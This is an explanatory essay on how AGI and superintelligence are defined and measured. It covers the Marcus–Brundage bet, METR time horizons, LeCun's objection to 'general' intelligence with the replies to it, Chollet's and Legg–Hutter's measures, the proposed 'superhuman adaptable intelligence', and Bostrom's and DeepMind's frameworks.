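AI has made the most obvious progress on proofs. Converting a proof means rewriting it in a formal language so that a program can check every step. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* [GPT-6 is already so strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?] (2026) reports that OpenAI solved ten open mathematical problems in August, one of them open since 1999. OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscript along with formal proofs that a computer can verify. However, the bet is about converting other people's proofs, and these were OpenAI's own. Marcus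 and Brundage later specified that AI should convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. They limited the test to proofs that build on existing formal libraries or can be traced back to them with a little extra reading.

The difficulty of this task depends heavily on the pass mark. *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, a prediction market, counts the same task as done if an AI can convert 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to the main preprint server that year. An AI with a 75% chance on each paper would have a 0.3% chance of converting 20 in a row. It would need about 97% per paper to have an even chance of converting all 20.

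The same mathematical results are relevant to the discovery task, but Marcus and Brundage also require that a discovery be "paradigm-shifting". The judges will decide whether a solution to an old problem qualifies and how much human help went into it.

For video games, the closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small abstract games that come without rules or a stated goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the model. But Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports a much lower score with the benchmark's standard software, which is the same for every company's model. Because Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring, their judges might accept the higher score. According to Huxiu, the model also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That counts against the claim that current techniques can't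 handle novelty, although "almost any new video game" includes much larger and messier games than these.

Evidence on the coding task is mixed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, concluded after early access to Astra that it could automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarized in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for programming. None of these results directly tests a 10,000-line program, but a system that fails three-quarters of complex coding tasks probably can't reliably write one without bugs.

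The kitchen task looks furthest away. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a website that tracks AI milestones, lists the model's success rates as 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 40% for sealing a ziplock bag. If a meal took five steps, each as hard for the robot as sealing the bag, it would complete all five about 1% of the time.

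Musk's side could have won the proposed 2029 bet without a robot cook or flawless code, because the film, the novel and the proofs would have been enough. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030, but only a 17% chance that Brundage would win. Brundage's bet is much harder to win, because even if the judges accepted the proofs, the video games and the discoveries, AI would still need to do five of the other seven tasks by the end of 2027.

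### How small error rates add up

Marcus's emphasis on reliability makes more sense for long jobs than for single questions. If a job has *n* essential steps, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A job of 100 steps therefore succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%. Two systems with these per-step success rates would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

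Marcus's coding task is an extreme case. If each line of code has one chance in 10,000 of containing a bug, a 10,000-line program has a 37% chance of being bug-free. A 90% chance would require a rate of about one bug in 95,000 lines.

Workers check their work and fix mistakes, and AI systems can too. The table adds a checker to the same system, which has 100 steps and a 99% chance of success on each. The checker reviews each step and never rejects correct work. If it rejects a step, the system tries that step once more. If it rejects the second try too, the system stops and reports the problem.

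| Checking | Correct result | Faulty result, no warning | Stops and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0% |
| Catches half of errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 89.7% | 9.5% | 0.8% |
| Catches 90%, but every retry repeats the mistake | 36.6% | 3.9% | 59.5% |

With a good checker, the 99% system does about as well as an unchecked 99.9% system, but it needs 100 checks and, on average, about one repeated step. In the last row, trying again doesn't help because the system's mistakes come from a lack of ability. Checking is still valuable because the user rarely receives a faulty result without warning. This is close to what Marcus means by a machine that can identify what it can't do.

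Checking work well is easiest when a program can tell right from wrong, as with formal proofs, and harder when the work calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model that can't design a useful evaluation may not be very good at checking one either.

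### METR's time horizons

METR measures reliability on longer jobs with a time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the AI often works several times faster. In the March 2025 paper that introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Since May 2026, it has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that long.

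The horizon shrinks sharply when the required success rate rises. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, at 80%. These figures may belong to an older model, since *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the same 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February, but the drop is the same whichever model they describe.

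That is a steeper fall than the simple calculation predicts. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours. An 80% horizon of 70 minutes suggests that the system also fails some fairly short tasks, regardless of how many steps they have. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. The consistent failures look more like the gaps in ability that Marcus describes than like occasional slips.

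METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, the figure most relevant to Marcus's standard. Estimating one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the existing horizons are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

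Ordinary work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September with an equivalent figure of about 12 minutes, based on AI's success inside OpenAI. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a different index, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to fulfill. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own work.

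### Objections

People also forget instructions, misread contracts and crash cars, so it seems unfair to deny that a machine is intelligent because it sometimes makes mistakes. Marcus answers with the calculator again. People buy machines to do what they ask, he says, and a calculator that was merely better than the best human at arithmetic would still be a bad calculator. That is a sensible standard for a product, but it is stricter than Marcus's own definition, which requires reliability only "comparable to" that of humans. A stronger reply would be that human mistakes are easier to guard against. An accountant who can't answer a tax question will often say so, and colleagues learn which kinds of work to double-check, whereas an AI may solve a very hard problem and then get an easy one wrong with equal confidence.

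Some readers of Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that several tasks demand exceptional human talent. The bettors' own classification supports this objection: four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. A system that did only the six easier tasks would lose the bet, even though few people could match it. Marcus generally answers such complaints by saying that two of the five tasks in the 2022 letter were already beyond ordinary people, and that people in the field found those criteria reasonable at the time. His criteria are consistent, but this doesn't explain why an AGI should have to write like a Pulitzer winner when almost no human can. The bet makes more sense as a one-way test, because eight successes would be good evidence of AGI, but seven would not show that a system falls short of human intelligence.

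Another reader pointed out that a single lucky legal brief might count as success. The bet is based on a definition that stresses reliability, so the judges would have to fix this gap by asking for many briefs. Marcus also relies on their discretion for other hard cases. When someone asked how an AI should interpret a film that leaves a character's fate open, he replied that a great answer would admit the uncertainty and give considerations on each side.

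Critics also suspect that skeptics raise the standard whenever AI improves. Legg suggested this in 2023, and Marcus replied, "Whose goal post changed? Not mine." The wording of Marcus's definition has stayed the same since 2022, but the tests have changed. The pass mark rose from three tasks out of five to eight out of ten, and the new list included prizewinning books and screenplays. But Marcus and Brundage made the tests easier in other ways, by dropping the kitchen task and narrowing the range of proofs. Marcus published these changes, and Brundage agreed to the new list.

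More seriously, the definition sets no numerical threshold for "comparable" reliability. However good a system becomes, someone can find a mistake that a person would not have made, and Marcus could cite it as evidence that the system doesn't meet the definition as written. The 20-paper rule for proofs avoids this problem by fixing the sample and the pass mark in advance. Neither bet has a similar rule for films, novels or code.

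## Is human intelligence general? LeCun's objection and the replies

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, objects to the word "general" in artificial general intelligence. People call an AI general if it can do what humans do, but LeCun thinks humans are specialists who cannot see the limits of their own specialty. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence". That December, he told a podcast that the whole concept of general intelligence was "complete BS", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

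If LeCun is right, "human-level" is an arbitrary mark on a much longer scale, and an AI could be far more capable than a person without resembling one.

### Chess and cats

LeCun said on the podcast that humans "suck" at chess. A strong chess program searches a tree of moves and replies, and people lack both the speed and the memory to do the same. In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, apply this to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because he is as well adapted to the game as a human can be, yet would lose to programs that are not particularly difficult to write.

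The example shows that human skill has a ceiling, not that it is narrow. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used chess to make nearly the opposite point in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wrote that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

LeCun's second example is Moravec's paradox: computers do badly at things people find easy, such as walking, and well at things people find hard. LeCun says computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution. Our ancestors needed to move around to survive, so we do it without effort and wrongly assume it is simple. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about which abilities are basic or advanced. But it doesn't show that people are narrow, because they can learn calculus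 as well as walk, even though our ancestors didn't need calculus to survive.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning or search method beats every other method on every problem. A method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse on others.

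The theorem assumes that all possible problems are equally likely. Suppose a dealer lays out four cards, each red or black, and a learner sees the first three and guesses the fourth. One learner expects patterns to continue, so after three reds it guesses red. A contrary learner guesses black. If all 16 possible rows are equally likely, the fourth card is red half the time whatever came before, so both learners are right half the time. But if the dealer favors rows that continue a pattern, the first learner is right more often.

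Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for search problems. All methods perform equally well on average only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". For example, suppose each problem is to find the highest point on a map. A set of maps is closed under permutation if shuffling the heights among the squares of any map in the set always produces another map in the set. Nearly all the shuffled maps look like static, and walking uphill is no help on them. Igel and Toussaint note that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

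*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) goes further and argues that real-world problems share a good deal of structure and that neural networks suit this structure, so the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but it leaves open whether one method could be good at nearly all the problems that arise in a world with stable objects and regular physical laws. Being good at nearly all of those problems is closer to what most people mean by "general".

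Goldfeder and colleagues also put the argument in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks can give each one almost nothing. That is true if the system treats all tasks equally. But it could instead spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after, and so on. It would then cover an infinite list and neglect only the tasks that matter least.

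### Counting what a brain can represent

LeCun has another argument, which he once called "a quasi-mathematical demonstration". He gave an early version in an interview (AI Podcast Clips, *Yann LeCun*) and one with more complete figures in December 2025.

About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fiber is either on or off, so that the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different pictures. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, assigns "yes" or "no" to every one of them. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to do that, and each is a different function. Now suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that 32 bits describe each one. The whole brain then takes 3.2×10^15 bits to describe, so it can represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) functions. That is a vanishingly small share of the total. (In the interview LeCun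 gave the number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is really the number of pictures. The argument would fail with that figure, because a brain has far more possible states.)

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion applies to every physical machine. A grid of eight by eight black-or-white squares can show 2^64 pictures, and storing a yes-or-no answer for each would take about 1.8×10^19 bits, nearly 6,000 times the capacity LeCun allows the brain. For a grid of 18 by 18 squares, the list of answers would need more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. By this standard, even a computer made from all of those atoms would be "ridiculously specialized", LeCun's phrase for people. Since the argument applies equally to a brain, a thermostat and that computer, we can't use it to determine which of them is more general.

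Almost all of the functions LeCun counts are also patternless. One can make a typical function by flipping a coin for every possible picture and writing down the results. This lack of pattern is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of bits. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits. So nearly all of these functions have no description much shorter than the complete list of answers. No learner could do well on them, because the next answer can't be predicted from the ones it has seen. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that objects like this make up nearly everything mathematically possible but are extremely uncommon in practice.

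LeCun partly anticipated this objection. In the interview he said that we think we are general because we can't imagine the tasks we are unable to grasp. His example was a gas, which we describe by its pressure, volume and temperature. These numbers leave out the position and motion of every molecule, and we call the missing information entropy, or experience it as heat. LeCun thinks the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that we are not wired to perceive. That is possible, but it is an empirical claim, and counting functions provides no evidence for it.

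The counting argument proves that no finite system can do everything, so anyone who calls a system general has to say which tasks they mean. A definition of AGI that requires "any task whatsoever" describes something nobody can build.

LeCun makes a better case in the same interview when he imagines a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibers in a random but fixed order. The baby would receive the same information as before, but neighboring points in the world would no longer arrive at neighboring places in the brain. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because cells in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbors. Unlike the coin-flip functions, this task has plenty of structure. The surgeon's rearrangement can be described in only about 18 million bits, and a neural network that connects every pixel to every unit would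 learn scrambled pictures exactly as well as normal ones. If LeCun is right about the child, this is a fairly simple task at which people are much worse than a simple machine. However, the same machine would need far more examples than a child to learn from ordinary pictures, because it would first have to learn that neighboring points tend to belong together.

### Hassabis's reply

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to the podcast on X, writing that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but he said generality is about what a system could learn in principle. According to The Decoder, he argued that the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable,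 given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

LeCun answered that real minds have bounded resources, and that a brain is hopelessly inefficient at most computing problems. Goldfeder and colleagues developed this answer two months later. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but say it wouldn't matter if they were, because with finite memory, time and attention people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". For example, someone with unlimited paper could work through a chess program's calculations by hand. But if the program examines 100 million positions a second, a person examining one position a second would need more than three years, without sleep, to match one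 second of its work. In Hassabis's sense, that person can play chess as well as the program, but they would be far too slow for a real game.

In principle, then, almost any computer is general. Given unlimited memory and time, a laptop or the hardware inside Deep Blue could run every AI model ever built. But someone would still have to supply the right program, and finding that program is most of what we mean by learning. LeCun's counting argument has the opposite fault, since nothing is general by that standard.

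Hassabis had a better argument when he used chess as evidence for general intelligence. He said it was amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Chess is the weakest of these examples because people designed the game to suit human minds. But people have also learned a great deal about aerodynamics and quantum physics, which nobody designed to suit us.

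### Universal intelligence

The universal intelligence that Hassabis mentioned has a formal definition. Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

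Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits needed to describe it, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 30-bit environment about one in a billion.

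Legg and Hutter show how this works by comparing Deep Blue with a very simple learner. The learner keeps a table of its past observations, actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue performs very well in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, but fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. The simple learner gets the higher score, even though it would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, because it earns some reward in a huge number of environments, many of them simple and therefore heavily weighted.

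Legg and Hutter had already answered the objection that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They said the theorem doesn't apply because they don't treat all environments as equally likely. Their reply also answers much of the counting argument, since patternless tasks take so many bits to describe that they have almost no weight in Legg and Hutter's measure.

They agree with LeCun about people, however. They call the brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the human senses, and they suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the score to check, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can work out in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a later attempt to build a usable test, describes the original as only a theoretical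 definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

The measure also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language can lengthen or shorten a description by up to a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold, so whoever uses the measure still has to decide which environments count as simple.

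The formula also ignores efficiency, which matters more for the dispute with LeCun because his objection is about what minds can do with limited resources. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table of precomputed answers. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every possible future, and that no real computer could run.

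### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks. If two students start with the same knowledge and learn to play the piano equally well, but one needs a year of lessons and the other needs ten, Chollet would call the first a more intelligent learner.

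Chollet wanted to define intelligence so that developers couldn't achieve it just by training a program on more data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet thinks a program like this has high skill but little intelligence.

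For each task, the formula roughly multiplies the skill that the system reaches by how hard the task was to generalize to, and divides the result by the sum of prior knowledge and experience:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

It then multiplies this by the value of the task and averages over the tasks in the scope. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so we can leave out the skill term when comparing them. The first has prior knowledge of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The second has prior knowledge of 0.2 and experience of 0.6, so it scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which makes the first system twice as intelligent on this task.

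Generalization difficulty measures how far the final solution differs from the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. Chollet imagines a program that learns to label points on a line from two examples: −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits them is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly. If the simplest rule works on every new point, the difficulty is zero and we learn nothing about intelligence from the task.

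Chollet agrees with LeCun that people are not general in an absolute sense, and has better evidence than the counting argument. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb a computer could use. They are excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically unable to do it in four. These tasks have short, clear rules, so nobody can dismiss them as noise.

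But Chollet keeps the word "general" in a limited sense. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running in East Africa and would not survive on Venus or in most of the universe, yet people climb Everest, play basketball and swim across lakes. Evolution selected for adaptability, so human bodies and minds can do far more than the tasks that shaped them. Chollet concludes that generality comes in degrees and is always relative to a scope of tasks, and that AI researchers should use the human scope because it is the only one they can meaningfully approach at present.

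This leaves a smaller gap between general and universal intelligence than Hassabis suggested. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter's formula still works with a smaller set of environments in place of all computable ones. If the set contained only human tasks, the formula would measure something close to what Hassabis calls general intelligence, though it would still ignore efficiency. LeCun, Hassabis, Chollet and Legg could all accept that people are very broad compared with chess programs and very narrow compared with everything computable. They still disagree about which comparison the word "general" should refer to.

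*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but not that intelligence is only efficient learning. Chollet's formula gives a low score to a system that already knows how to do a task. That makes sense for studying learning, but an employer would be glad to hire someone who already knew the job.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI. They think every leading definition of it, including the Charter's, fails at least one of their three criteria (feasibility, internal consistency and assessability).

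| Definition | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general, and the target is too narrow |
| Do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can (Hassabis) | Not consistent | It is limited to humans and leaves out physical tasks |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet admits that humans are general only "in a limited sense" |
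| Do a wide range of tasks at or above human level (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible | It demands performance instead of adaptation, which finite resources can't provide |
| Achieve goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | No finite system can be strong in all computable environments |

The first three verdicts are mostly objections to the word "general". Chollet's formula explicitly applies to a chosen scope, so it contradicts itself only if "general" has to mean "universal". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal, and that the belief that human intelligence is general has led people to define AGI as an imitation of humans. That is a fair point about research priorities, because people were never good at predicting the shapes of proteins, and a field that aimed only to copy people might not have tried it.

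The verdict on Legg and Hutter is mistaken because their measure is a scale, not a target. No finite agent can reach the maximum, but agents can still score higher or lower, just as a thermometer works even though nothing can reach absolute zero. The verdict on Morris and colleagues is also too hasty, because their definition requires a wide range of tasks, not an infinite one.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement for AGI. An AI qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. They say their definition is most similar to Chollet's, but they refuse to call SAI general and don't want to benchmark progress against people.

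The main gap in the definition is that "utility" is left undefined. SAI covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have utility, a condition meant to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues admit the gap, mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, and leave the choice to others, calling it "largely orthogonal" to their argument. But which of two systems is better can depend on that choice. Suppose one system learns commercial tasks in an hour and scientific tasks in 100 hours, while another learns either kind in 20 hours. The first is far ahead if utility means profit, but the second is ahead if it means scientific knowledge. Using economic value would also bring back the problem that AI lowers the price of whatever it does well.

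The part of the definition about human tasks has a similar problem. In the body of the paper, SAI must exceed humans at "any task humans can do", which includes juggling, gossip and whistling. The abstract limits this to anything "important" that humans can do, but that requires a list of what is important, so it is incomplete in the same way as "utility".

Learning speed is easier to measure than importance, but the result depends on the units. A program that masters a game in an hour by playing a million simulated rounds is faster by the clock than a child who needs ten hours and 50 rounds. The child needs far less experience, which matters more when each attempt is expensive or dangerous, as in surgery. Chollet lists computing power, time, energy and risk as alternative things to minimize, and subtracts any advantage from prior knowledge. Without that subtraction, a system that already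 had the answers stored would get a perfect score for speed.

### Does SAI ask for less than AGI?

SAI is in most respects more demanding than AGI, though it sounds more modest. Many definitions of AGI require a system to match people, often only at cognitive tasks, and sometimes only at most of them. SAI requires a system to exceed people at any task, including physical ones, and then to learn things that nobody can do. Even the strict definition of AGI that Sarma and colleagues list, which requires matching the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, excludes physical work such as plumbing.

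The definition of SAI is easier to meet in one way, because the system doesn't have to be able to do anything at first. A robot that started out knowing nothing, but could surpass the best human at any job after a week of practice, would be an SAI even though it would not yet meet the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI. SAI also excludes some systems that would be AGI by most definitions, such as one that equaled the best humans at everything but could never improve. But Goldfeder and colleagues set no time limit on learning, so their definition as written would include a system that took 50 years to become a better plumber than any human.

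LeCun expects machines to eventually surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, although he doesn't think they will want to dominate anyone. Most people would call such machines AGI, or superintelligence, so his rejection of the term shouldn't reassure or alarm anyone about how capable AI will become. He and Hassabis disagree much more about how to build them. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), LeCun said that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He wants systems to learn world models, which are internal simulations that predict an action's consequences before the system takes it. His new company hopes to build these models from video.

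### Specialists and general-purpose models in 2026

Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialized AI systems will work better than general ones, with the slogan that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They compare AI systems to organisms and companies, which tend to do better when they adapt closely to one niche. They point out that training a single model on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", where improving at one task makes it worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that made large gains in predicting protein structures with an architecture and training designed for that one problem.

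AlphaFold is good evidence that specialists are useful, but it is a poor example of adaptable intelligence because it can't adapt to anything very different from proteins. The people at DeepMind did the adapting when they built it. Chollet argues more generally that when an engineer studies a problem and writes a program to solve it, the intelligence is the engineer's. A collection of specialists would qualify as SAI only if the AI could produce new specialists without its engineers.

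Two developments in 2026 are hard to reconcile with the slogan. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* [Is superintelligence already among us?] recounts that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The problem is more than 160 years old, and Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for office work and programming. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked a new version of Claude for something impressive to show readers. From this single request, it made a video with a twist ending, which Mollick judged to be at the level of a human expert. Mollick still found important areas where the model falls well behind people, but says they are no longer a matter of simple errors.

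Neither example disproves the claim that a specialist would beat a generalist with the same resources, since nobody made that comparison. The claim depends on how much different tasks have in common. Suppose each of 50 tasks requires 10 units of training in shared abilities, such as language and reasoning, and 1 unit of its own. Training 50 specialists takes 550 units, but training one general model takes only 60. If the tasks had nothing in common, a single model would lose this advantage and might suffer from negative transfer. Proteins and laundry may well be that far apart, but law, programming and mathematics evidently share some abilities.

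Goldfeder and colleagues weaken their case by allowing that a general system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". They note that some large models already do this by sending each query to a different subset of their parameters. If that is right, a single AI could fold both proteins and laundry by using different parts of itself, and the slogan no longer gives engineers a reason to build two. A general model can also write or run specialized software, so it doesn't need to be good at chess if it can install a chess program.

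LeCun's argument holds up best for physical work. After the Riemann proof, he pointed out that AI still can't do practical tasks that a child learns naturally, and the robot that sealed a ziplock bag in only 40% of attempts supports him. His preferred approach has had some success here. Language Log quotes the results of V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta. It was trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then use robot arms to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere in two laboratories it had no data from, without any training for that task. This is the kind of fast adaptation that SAI calls for, but the model achieved it by learning very broadly first.

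General-purpose models also have an acknowledged weakness in adaptation. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, says their reasoning keeps getting more general and that seven years ago he would probably have called them AGI, but that they still cannot learn from experience. By the standard of Goldfeder and colleagues, that inability is a more serious fault than trying to do too many things.

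## What would make an AI superhuman?

Skill and breadth are separate scales. A pocket calculator is very good at a narrow range of tasks, while the first language models could attempt many tasks but did most of them poorly. Superintelligence (ASI) needs a lot of skill and breadth. Definitions differ over how much, and over whether the AI must outperform one expert, the best expert in each field, or a whole research community.

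### Good, Bostrom and the Statement on Superintelligence

The idea of superhuman AI is older than the term AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as people could keep it under control.

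Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument relies only on the ability to design machines. A system that excelled at AI research but was bad at poetry could therefore start the explosion without being ultraintelligent. It may also not be enough to surpass any one person, because large teams design today's AI systems. A machine that far outdid the best engineer might still get less done than a laboratory with a thousand engineers, unless its owner ran many copies.

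In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that this definition excludes chess programs. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarizes the three forms that Bostrom said a superintelligence could take.

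Suppose a city wants to redesign its bus network. A speed superintelligence does what a human planner does, but much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would finish a year's work (2,000 hours) in two hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, perhaps thousands of ordinary planners who each take a few streets and coordinate extremely well. Adding planners helps most when they can work on separate parts at the same time, and much less when each step depends on the one before. A quality superintelligence would find a design that human planners would never think of in practice, however long they worked.

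In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The call doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. Under the second reading, a developer could build a system that outperformed every individual without breaking the prohibition.

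### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. General systems can handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
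| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 (2023 versions) |
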